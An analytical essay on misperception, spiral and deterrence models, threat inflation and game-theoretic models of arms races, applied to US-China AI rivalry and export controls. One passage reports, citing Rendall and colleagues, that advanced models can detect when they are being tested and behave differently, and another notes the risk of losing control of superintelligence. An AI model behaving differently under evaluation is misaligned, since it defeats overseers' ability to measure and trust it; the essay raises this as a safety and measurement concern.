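# Misperception, spirals and threat inflation in the US-China AI rivalry

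## The security dilemma, the spiral model and threat inflation

The United States and China are the world's two leading producers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. In the study of international politics, misperception means leaders' mistakes about other countries' strength, aims or likely reactions. Such mistakes have fed arms races and wars. If Washington and Beijing each overestimate the strength of the other's AI or the hostility of its plans, both may end up racing, which means speeding up AI development to stay ahead and sacrificing safety, money or cooperation to do so, even though restraint would serve both better. They could also err the other way and overlook a real danger.

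Most of the AI in question comes from private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, rather than from the two governments. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, an early attempt to apply the theory to AI, saw this as a complication because armed forces had developed most earlier military technology themselves, whereas commercial demand drives AI and the work depends on a global supply chain. Within that chain, Washington has put the most pressure on advanced chips, through export controls, which are legal limits on selling the chips and chipmaking tools abroad.

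Meserole named two reasons each side fears falling behind. A rival might use ordinary AI in an unexpected way, as Germany did with its tanks and aircraft at the start of the Second World War, or it might build AI so much better that its military lead became insurmountable. Each side also makes a public case for keeping up. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to the American government's AI Action Plan, which talks of winning the AI race, and to the export controls and blacklisting of Chinese firms that Washington justifies on national security grounds. Xiao writes that from China's side, the same measures look like an effort to contain Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and deny the country its right to technological progress. Anyone in Beijing who sees them that way has a further reason not to fall behind.

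### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. Under anarchy, a group that fears attack gathers power to ward it off. Its neighbours then have more to fear and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar problem in *History and Human Relations* (1951), with a focus on psychology. He argued that a statesman feels his own fear keenly, knows that he means no harm, and cannot see why anybody should be afraid of him.

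*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the definition that most scholars now use. A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. This problem is mostly absent from private life, where people can put bars on their windows or move to a quieter district without giving their neighbors cause for alarm.

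Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever British ministers intended. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest by the German army, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls this position half correct. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that the Royal Navy could cut off German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

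The severity of the security dilemma depends mainly, in Jervis's account, on how much harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival and was wrong. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Americans disagreed about whether they were in that position when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The claim that a country cannot safely fall behind in AI, even briefly, resembles the advocates' argument. If it is true, waiting for clear evidence of the rival's intentions becomes very dangerous, and a small suspicion is enough to justify a race.

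Governments can enter an arms race without misreading each other. In *Three Types of Spirals*, a set of teaching notes, Van Evera describes governments that know their armaments threaten others and will provoke a response, but arm anyway because they see no other way to be safe. He calls this tragedy and distinguishes it from two kinds of blunder: threatening others in the false belief that threats make them compliant, and injuring others' interests without realising that those interests exist. He prefers to keep "security dilemma" for the tragedy and "spiral model" for the blunders. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) ties the two concepts more closely together, treating the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. On both accounts, an AI race would not by itself show that either government had misread the other.

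### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two accounts of how conflicts grow. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, breaks each into steps.

In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security. One threatens or punishes the other, expecting better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first government concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two countries with only minor differences can end up in a confrontation or a war this way, so the remedy under this model is conciliation.

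In the deterrence model, one side really is aggressive. Its opponent offers concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the aggressor takes them as proof that pressure works and demands more. When the opponent later decides to stand firm, the aggressor no longer believes its warnings, goes too far and sets off a war. The remedy is to stand firm from the start. According to the handout, the spiral model involves one mistake (each side believes punishment will calm the other) and the deterrence model involves two (the opponent believes concessions will calm the aggressor, and the aggressor then believes the opponent will never fight).

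Suppose one state cuts off a rival's supply of chips and the rival responds by doubling its spending on AI. An adviser who accepts the spiral model will think the rival is frightened and protecting itself, and will recommend easing the restrictions. One who accepts the deterrence model will think the rival had this ambition all along, and will recommend tightening the restrictions because retreating now would reward defiance. The next round will not settle the disagreement either, because if the restrictions tighten and the rival spends still more, the first adviser will say that the pressure made things worse and the second that there was too little of it.

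The two advisers disagree because they hold different beliefs about the rival. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argued that spiral theorists and defenders of deterrence disagreed about the Cold War because they perceived Soviet intentions differently, not because they had different values, methods or general views of international relations. Jervis was especially critical of the spiral theorists for assuming, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo and acted out of fear. The same problem arises in the AI debate. Xiao treats the US-China competition as a security dilemma and concludes that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path. That is good advice if both governments are security seekers, meaning states that would accept restraint if they were confident that the rival would too. If either government is set on dominance,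 it is the approach that deterrence theorists warn against.

Some features of a case help to choose between the models. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only probing to find out whether others have noticed. Firmness is riskier against a state that has forgotten its own past aggressions, such as Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, and therefore sees firmness as an unprovoked attack. Concessions are more dangerous when they add to the other side's power, because that side can later take what it could not have taken before. Advanced chips plausibly add to power in this way, but it is harder to say whether an exchange of safety research would.

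Rising tension alone does not prove the spiral model right. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, gives the example of the United States and Japan in the 1930s, which traded threats and sanctions until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Both sides misread things, but Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan have it, so the escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Jervis advises governments that cannot tell which kind of rival they face to look for policies that will not fail disastrously if they guess wrong. Such policies would be firm enough not to tempt an aggressor and reassuring enough not to frighten anyone else. He adds that neither officials nor academics have fully worked out how to do this.

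### Overestimates and threat inflation

A government can overestimate a rival's capability, its hostility, or both. A capability overestimate is a belief that the rival's AI is stronger, or advancing faster, than it is. The "missile gap", the American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, was a similar mistake about weapons. A hostility overestimate is a belief that the rival is more aggressive, or more set on dominance, than it is.

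Strength alone does not make a state seem threatening. After Hitler's rise, as Jervis recounts in his 1978 article, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more arms. Governments can also be right about a rival's capabilities and wrong about its intentions, or the reverse. American officials could know exactly how good Chinese models are and still misjudge what Beijing means to do with them. Either estimate can be the less accurate one. Jervis cites the historian Ernest May's argument that before 1914 governments judged their adversaries' intentions more accurately than their capabilities. Before the Second World War, they judged capabilities badly, greatly overrating strategic bombing, and few people expected Germany's offensive to defeat France, but they judged intentions even worse, above all Hitler's.

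Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. As he partly concedes, the historical evidence for this is skewed, because scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations and know little about how accurately friendly governments see each other.

Threat inflation, by contrast, means presenting a danger, even a real one, to an audience as greater than the available evidence supports, whether sincerely or not. In their edited volume *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer describe it as an effort by elites to raise more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. An intelligence chief who privately thinks that a rival is two years behind, but tells legislators that it has caught up, is inflating the threat without overestimating it. An analyst who reports in good faith, on the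 best available evidence, that the rival has caught up is not inflating the threat, even if the estimate later turns out to be too high.

It is hard to say what a disinterested analysis of a threat would have concluded. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), a study of the American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003, Chaim Kaufmann looked for several signs of inflation. Two were claims outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible and worst-case assertions on a series of largely unrelated questions. Another was a stricter standard of proof for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence. He also looked for circular arguments, in which the speaker cites hostile intentions as proof that weapons exist and the weapons as proof of hostile intentions. Analysts can check for all of these in the public record without knowing what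 the speaker privately believed.

### When a belief counts as a misperception

Jervis separates the question of whether a belief was wrong from the question of whether it was unreasonable on the evidence then available, because the two call for different kinds of evidence and often get different answers. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He said he foresaw this because he "knew the Germans better" than the military officials who disagreed with him, but Jervis doubts that he had reasoned better than they had or could point to more evidence. In his 1968 article, Jervis also warns that a view which later proves false may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the true one, or more.

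Jervis uses "misperception" loosely, for almost any inaccurate inference. A stricter use, in which the belief has to fail on both counts, is fairer to people who had to decide before the facts were known, but it is harder to apply. Nobody can be sure of a state's intentions, even with all of its archives open. Officials also usually deal in probabilities. If an adviser gives China a one-in-five chance of overtaking American developers within a year and it does not, that doesn't prove the adviser wrong. Judging the adviser's accuracy would require many such estimates.

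For the same reason, preparing for the worst is not a misperception in itself. A one-in-five chance of a large enough loss justifies expensive precautions, even if the loss never comes. The planner goes wrong by treating the worst case as the likely one, or by assuming that the only downside of precautions is the money spent on them. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, once argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. This argument leaves out the security dilemma, since the build-up might alarm a rival that would otherwise have held back. Leaders can also worry too much about alarming a rival. Partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, British governments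 in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes in a footnote, shows how prudent planning can favour competition without making any false statement. It considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the railways would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum therefore recommended building, but it did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

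## Why states misread rivals, and why AI is hard to read

### Four recurring errors

Jervis thought that leaders misread their rivals in predictable ways. In his 1968 article and 1976 book, he used diplomatic history and experimental psychology to describe errors that recur in very different governments. Four of them apply readily to AI.

People fit new evidence to what they already believe. Jervis did not consider this foolish in itself, because scientists also keep a well-supported theory despite one odd result. But he argued that beliefs most influence how people interpret evidence when the evidence is ambiguous and the beliefs are confidently held. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw no sign of goodwill and suggested that the men might be put to work making atomic bombs.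 Similarly, an American official who is sure that Beijing wants to dominate AI canr​ead a Chinese company's release of a strong open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) as a bid to make the world's developers dependent on China, and can still see secrecy if the company keeps its next model to itself.

Beliefs can also produce false comfort. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes how Western observers in the 1990s took China's market reforms as steps towards a liberal economy with independent companies. The Chinese government kept important powers over business throughout, but these observers expected liberalisation after the Soviet collapse and gave those powers little weight. When Xi Jinping later tightened control, they saw this as an unprecedented reversal.

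Governments also tend to see a rival as more centralised and purposeful than it is. Officials know the quarrels and blunders behind their own side's decisions but see only the results of the other side's. An American reading a new Chinese AI regulation may therefore assume that the party leadership designed it as part of a grand strategy. The researcher Matt Sheehan, whose work Kot summarises, traced these regulations to a long back-and-forth among people inside and outside the party-state. Someone in Beijing could make the same mistake about Washington's 2019 decision to cut the telecoms company Huawei off from American technology. The official grounds were mainly breaches of sanctions on Iran, but according to Kot, Washington also wanted leverage in trade talks. Chinese companies are still not independent of their government. It holds a "golden share" (a stake with special rights) and a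 board seat in a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and could use such powers even if it rarely does.

A government with limited aims tends to assume that everyone else can see they are limited, like the statesman Butterfield described. After Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, later denied that it intended to stifle China's modernisation. But the American analyst Jon Bateman thought the controls would openly block China from becoming an advanced economic peer. An official who thinks Yellen's assurance is obviously true will probably see Chinese retaliation as aggression. If the real aims were wider than the stated ones, however, Beijing's alarm was not a misreading.

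The last error is misjudging one's own influence on a rival. Jervis found that governments overrate their influence when a rival does what they want. When the rival does something unwelcome, they tend to blame its internal drives and overlook their own provocation, and they often assume the rival meant to hurt them. If a Chinese developer trains a smaller model than expected, an American official may credit the chip controls, though the company may have run short of money. If the developer doubles its spending, the same official may say that Beijing had always planned it. Critics of the controls can also overrate American influence, by treating every Chinese AI programme as a response to Washington. Kot notes that Chinese technology companies rushed to build chatbots because they were impressed by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

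These tendencies don't prove that any particular estimate is wrong, but they suggest that errors are most likely where evidence is thin or ambiguous.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Late in the Cold War, American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs. Sarah Kreps's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, explains that nobody can count AI in the same way because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show which model is running inside or how good that model is. A better training method can also improve a model without any new construction.

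Private companies do much of the most advanced AI work, so they know more about it than most officials. Their timetables and incentives can differ from their government's. Kreps worries that this weakens signalling between states and that a company's misstep could start an escalation no government chose.

Even people with full access to a model struggle to judge how capable it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls current assessments imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour and often inaccurate. A model can seem more capable than it is if its training data contained the test questions, or less capable if the testers did not give it the tools it needed. The paper also notes that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. It raises this as a safety concern,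 but the same behaviour could also distort measurements of capability. Any measured gap between American and Chinese models therefore depends partly on the choice of test.

In the worst case, the two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger. Rendall and colleagues warn that both might then enter a war expecting to win, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's computer systems beforehand. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast it actually progresses. In the same collection, James Fearon argues in detail that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would probably not let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. If he is right but leaders in Beijing or Washington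 don't believe him, they may still be tempted to attack first.

In other respects AI is much easier to study than missiles were. American engineers can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it on anything, whereas in 1960 they could not test-fire a Soviet missile. Developers in both countries also publish papers on their methods, and they have to show customers what their products can do. Kreps adds that outsiders can track published test results, computing footprints and energy use without intrusive inspections. Meserole called markets an important source of information about AI capabilities and warned that separating the two economies would remove it. Strict trade restrictions could thus leave each government facing a weaker rival that it understands less well.

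A downloaded model, however, shows only what its developer chose to release. The developer may have a better one, so open-weight models indicate a country's minimum capability but not its maximum. Openness also doesn't show how the rival will use the technology. As Kot points out, anyone, including the Chinese armed forces, can adapt an open model for any purpose, and this adds to American fears.

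Kreps concludes that the long, murky period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that faster development could be safer if governments could watch each other's progress. The weak point in her argument is its assumption of moderate transparency. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy, and Kreps herself concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides could end up at a disadvantage. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. If secrecy increases with speed, her proposal would undermine the transparency it depends on.

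### Telling civilian AI from military AI

A government may know exactly how good a rival's model is and still not know whether the rival will use it to schedule deliveries or to supply an invasion. Kot calls the ease of telling military from civilian uses "dual-use distinguishability". When distinguishability is low, an aggressive state can pass off a military programme as civilian, and a peaceful state has trouble proving that its programme is purely civilian. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because checking how a country used it would require access to both its military and its economic secrets.

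Most earlier writers treated distinguishability as a property of the technology. Kot argues that it also depends on the country, particularly on how far private companies answer to the state and how closely civilian industry is tied to the armed forces. He notes that Taiwan has long dominated the making of advanced chips, yet this troubles Washington less than China's technological rise. The comparison is suggestive, but Taiwan's government is also friendly to the United States, which could explain the difference by itself.

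His main evidence is the history of American export controls on China. The United States kept an almost total embargo until 1971, assuming that any trade would strengthen the Chinese armed forces. In the 1980s the distinction between civilian and military buyers hardly mattered, because Washington was helping to arm China against the Soviet Union. It became important only after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when the United States banned arms sales but still wanted commercial trade. Rules from 1996 let American companies sell computers without a licence to Chinese civilian users up to 7,000 on the official scale of processing power, but to military users only up to 2,000.

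Kot argues that this system came under strain as Xi pushed "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces. The Entity List names foreign parties to which American exporters may not freely sell controlled goods. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712, an increase that made up about two-thirds of new Chinese listings in the period. The October 2022 controls went further and covered advanced chips for the whole country, including ordinary commercial products.

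American suspicion had some basis. Kot cites a 2021 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, which examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020. Private technology companies made up 60.8% of the known suppliers, and two-thirds of those companies had been founded since 2010. An American official therefore could not safely assume that a young private software company had no ties to the military.

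It is harder to show that low distinguishability caused the tighter controls. Kot uses the strictness of the controls to measure how threatened Washington felt, but trade bargaining can also make controls stricter, as it apparently did with Huawei. General hostility might also explain both the strict controls and the low distinguishability, since a government that already fears China will restrict trade and suspect Chinese companies of military ties. Kot acknowledges this and says the ideal test would compare two periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability, though he doubts that such a pair exists.

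He also studied only American perceptions. If close ties between industry and the armed forces make a country's AI alarming, Beijing has at least as much reason to worry as Washington. Kot cites the China specialist Tai Ming Cheung, who found that public and private institutions are more deeply integrated in American defence innovation than in China's. Chinese strategists have long treated the American system as both a threat and a model.

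### Whether intentions can be known at all

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, would not call such fear a misperception. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, which lie in leaders' minds and can change quickly. No higher authority will rescue a state that trusts the wrong rival, so he concludes that great powers do best to gain as much power as they can. On this view, an American government that raced against a peaceful China would not have erred, because it could not have known that China was peaceful or would stay so.

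Mearsheimer's argument is only about intentions, so it does not justify overestimating Chinese models. It also does not support claims to know that China is set on dominance, because on his premises nobody can know that either. Kot objects that a state's gains in power can backfire if they lead other states to unite or arm against it. He also faults Mearsheimer's kind of theory for offering little help to policymakers who want to reduce competition, but that is not evidence that the theory is false.

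Charles Glaser accepts that states cannot be certain of a rival's motives, but argues in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that security seekers can learn about them from actions that a hostile state would be less willing to take. The standard example is a state limiting itself to purely defensive weapons. An action that peaceful and hostile states would both take should change the estimate very little. Andrew Kydd's models of trust express this point in probabilities. Heavy Chinese investment in AI is such an action, since almost any large economy would invest in such a promising technology. On Glaser's account, it would be a mistake to treat the investment alone as strong evidence of hostility, even if China later turned out to be hostile.

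Glaser's approach needs actions that distinguish the two kinds of state, and AI may offer few of them. A government cannot reassure its rival by building only civilian AI if the rival can't tell civilian from military AI. Where the two are very hard to tell apart, Glaser's reasoning leads to conclusions close to Mearsheimer's.

The disagreement matters most in the argument over how broad chip controls should be. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, export-control specialists whom Kot quotes, read the October 2022 rule as treating China's ability to make advanced chips as a security risk, whatever the chips are for. That approach makes sense if nobody can know what China intends. But if Washington can infer those intentions from China's behaviour, narrower controls have the further benefit of letting Washington see what Chinese buyers do with the chips they get and show that US aims are limited.

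The two views also lead to different answers on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public, and they do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. Glaser could count this as weak evidence, since a secret programme might leave public behaviour unchanged. Mearsheimer would reply that China could change course next year. China could also look restrained to Washington for another reason. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, and then to take the results through espionage and put them to better use.

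Rendall and colleagues argue against racing on grounds that depend less on reading China correctly. They describe a "triple risk": the United States might lose the race, the race might set off a war, and either country might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The third danger exists even if China is hostile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an American lead would help with this danger because the United States could use part of its lead to do safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes a government willing to do so, and they see little sign of that willingness in the Trump administration. They also fear that American talk of a race could push China into racing.

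As a first step towards joint safety research, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They also want countries to share safety solutions they find independently, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They expect this to make AI safer and to signal cooperative intentions. The safety benefit is plausible, but the signal is probably weak, because a hostile government would also have reason to share such research. As Rendall and colleagues themselves say, no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence.

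## How a false estimate changes the decision to race

An overestimate of the threat matters only if it changes what a government does. An official who thinks China is 70% likely to hold back when the true figure is 95% has made a large mistake, but might recommend the same policy if given the correct figure. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate the mistakes that change the decision from those that don't.

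### The trust threshold

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs for the United States, where a higher number is better. China's payoffs mirror them.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), in which each side likes mutual restraint best but will race if it expects the other to race. Jervis used this game in 1978 to explain the security dilemma.

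Let p be the probability that China restrains. American restraint brings 4 if China restrains and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) on average. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3. The trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is one's own best choice, is therefore 2/3.

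If US officials overestimate China's hostility, they will underestimate p, the probability that China holds back. Suppose the true value is 0.8. Restraint is then worth 3.2 to the United States and racing 2.8, so it should hold back. But if officials believe that p is 0.5, they will value restraint at 2 and racing at 2.5, and they will race needlessly. If China makes the same mistake about the United States, both will race and each will get 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back. Afterwards, each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. A government can also err in the opposite direction, putting p at 0.8 when it is really 0.5 and holding back when it should have raced.

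A capability overestimate can instead distort the payoffs. Suppose American officials wrongly conclude that Chinese AI is so strong that restraining alone would be a disaster, worth −4 rather than 0. Restraint now makes sense only if 4p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which raises the threshold to 6/7, or about 0.86. The United States will race even if it correctly puts p at 0.8. Checking only its beliefs about Chinese intentions would not reveal the error.

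The threshold depends on two differences. The first is how much worse restraining is than racing if the rival races, which was 2 in the original example and 6 after the capability overestimate. The second is how much better restraining is than racing if the rival restrains, which was 1 in both cases. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of the two, so it rose from 2/3 to 6/7. A state also needs more trust when the benefit of matching a rival's restraint is smaller.

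That benefit can also be negative. If racing alone is worth 5 and the other original payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Even an American government certain of Chinese restraint would race, because 5 is more than 4, so correcting its beliefs about that restraint would not change its decision. To avoid a race, the two governments would have to change the payoffs, for example by adding a penalty for racing.

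But the 5 could itself be a mistake. Officials who exaggerate what the winner could do with advanced AI, or who overlook the danger of building it in a hurry, may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are really in an assurance game. They would need better information about the technology, and reassurance from Beijing could not replace it.

### When a stronger rival discourages racing

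A stronger rival can be a reason to race, but it can also be a reason to ease off, as a simple contest model shows. Economists use such models for innovation races between companies, and political scientists use them for wars.

Two states compete for a prize worth V. The first spends effort x, the second spends y, and the first wins with probability ax/(ax + y), where a is its relative strength. If a = 3, each unit of its effort counts for three of the rival's. Its expected payoff is its chance of winning times V, minus x. It adds effort until one more unit brings one more unit of expected winnings, which happens when Vay/(ax + y)² = 1. For the rival, the condition is Vax/(ax + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, so each side's effort is aV/(1 + a)².

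Each side's effort is greatest, at V/4, when the two are equally strong. If one side is three times as strong as the other (a = 3 or a = 1/3), each side's effort falls by a quarter, to 3V/16, because the stronger side can try less and still probably win, while the weaker side has less to gain by trying.

If the two countries are equal but both come to believe that China is three times as strong, they will race less than before. If the United States is three times as strong but both believe they are level, each will spend a third more than it would if it knew the truth. In this model, then, an exaggerated estimate of China speeds up the race most when China is behind but the estimate makes it look level.

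If only the Americans make that second mistake, they spend V/4. A China that knows the true ratio and sees this spending does best to spend about 0.12V, rather than the 0.19V it would spend against a well-informed America.

Believing that the rival is far ahead will not always calm a race, because that belief may come with a greater fear of losing. Doubling the value of the prize doubles the effort a government makes to win it. If a government concludes that its rival is three times as strong and that winning matters twice as much as it had thought, it will spend 3V/8, which is 50% more than the V/4 it would spend against an equal for the original prize, V.

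### What a government can learn from a build-up

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) examines how a rational state should revise the value of p. States in his model are either greedy or security seekers, and each is unsure which kind it faces and how much the other side fears it. Kydd found that an arms build-up should make the other side more afraid even if nobody has the psychological biases that Jervis described.

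Some more invented numbers show why. Suppose American officials think there is an 80% chance that China is a security seeker. They expect a greedy China to expand its military AI programme for certain, and a security-seeking China to do so one time in four, out of fear. Then they learn that China has expanded the programme. Out of 100 cases that fit their initial beliefs, China would be greedy in 20 and expand in all of them. It would be a security seeker in the other 80 and expand in 20 of those. Half of the expansions would therefore come from a greedy China, so the officials are right to lower their estimate from 80% to 50%. If they trust only a security seeker to show restraint in future, their estimate is now below the threshold of 2/3 and they will race.

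The weak point in this reasoning is the guess of one in four. Officials who cannot see why anyone would fear the United States might put it at one in twenty, and the same news would then reduce their estimate to one in six. This is how the blindness Butterfield described leads them to overestimate hostility. Officials who assume that any frightened country would expand such a programme risk the opposite error, because they will learn nothing from the expansion even if China is greedy.

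Kydd also found that the security seekers most likely to hold back to show their motives are weak states and states for which arms races and wars are especially expensive. Holding back is then a costly signal, the kind of action that Glaser's argument relies on, because a hostile state would be unwilling to take it. The concession has to be moderately risky. A greedy state would also make a concession with no military importance, so making one would not distinguish the two, while a security seeker might not dare to offer a very risky one.

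A large sacrifice is not enough to show that a state is trustworthy, as the payoffs from the original example show. A security seeker that persuades its rival to restrain itself moves from mutual racing (2) to mutual restraint (4), a gain of 2. A greedy state that deceives its rival into restraint can race alone (5), a gain of 3. The greedy state would therefore accept any fixed loss that the security seeker would accept. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Opening data centres to inspection could meet this condition if an honest government would lose a few commercial secrets and a dishonest one would have to give up its whole plan. A crisis hotline probably would not, because a hostile government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to one.

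Kydd develops the argument further in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where he defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In his central model, states can cooperate in a first round before the stakes rise. This first step may benefit them directly as well as reassure the rival, so they can begin to cooperate with less trust than they would need if they met only once. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects Kydd predicted. Their results count somewhat against Mearsheimer's pessimism about learning a rival's intentions, although volunteers in a laboratory do not risk their country's survival.

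Misreadings can also last longer if only one side knows about them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict traps. A government that doesn't know how its rival saw its last move has little chance to explain it.

### How small doubts can start an arms race

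In Kydd's 1997 model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that this result no longer holds if governments differ in degree and not just in kind.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets zero. A government that builds bears a cost that only it knows, which may be political or moral as well as financial. One that stays unarmed while its rival builds suffers a loss, and one that builds alone makes a small gain. For almost every government, the best outcome is that neither builds. The exceptions are the few whose cost is smaller than the gain from building alone, and they build whatever the rival does.

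Suppose the loss from being caught unarmed is 10, the gain from building alone is 0.08, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Then only 1 government in 100 would build whatever its rival did. But a government with a cost slightly above 0.08 knows it has a 1% chance of meeting such a rival, so it builds too. Counting all the governments that this risk persuades, 2.2% now build. That raises the danger for the rest, so the share rises to 3.8%, then 5.7%, then 8%, and reaches 100% after 14 steps. Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan.

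In this example, each government correctly puts the chance of facing a truly aggressive rival at 1%, but it arms because it knows how the rival will reason about that same chance. Real officials would have to follow this reasoning through many steps, though. If they stopped after two, fewer than 4% of governments would arm.

The spread of fear also depends on how costs are distributed among governments. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less and d is the loss from being caught unarmed. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the reasoning can stop with most governments still unarmed. Restraint also becomes possible if both governments know one government's costs, because the spiral requires distrust on both sides. In principle, greater openness in either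 Washington or Beijing could help even if the other remained secretive.

Talk can also help, even when lying carries no penalty. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each government first calls itself a dove or a hawk. Peaceful governments say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, which hope to arm against an unarmed rival. Governments in between say "hawk". They would build only if the rival did, so they most want to know what the rival will do. If both say "hawk", each knows the other is in between, and neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", they are usually peaceful and neither builds, though occasionally one is an aggressive government that lied. If aggressive governments are rare enough, talking first reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

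Diplomats seem unlikely to settle on exactly this code, and either side could ignore what the other says. Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples are also mixed. Winston Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and Germany refused. Hitler accepted a limit on his navy in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they cannot settle the argument between the spiral and deterrence models, because they assume that mutual distrust is the likely cause of war. They add that talking beforehand is useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

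### When accurate information raises the danger

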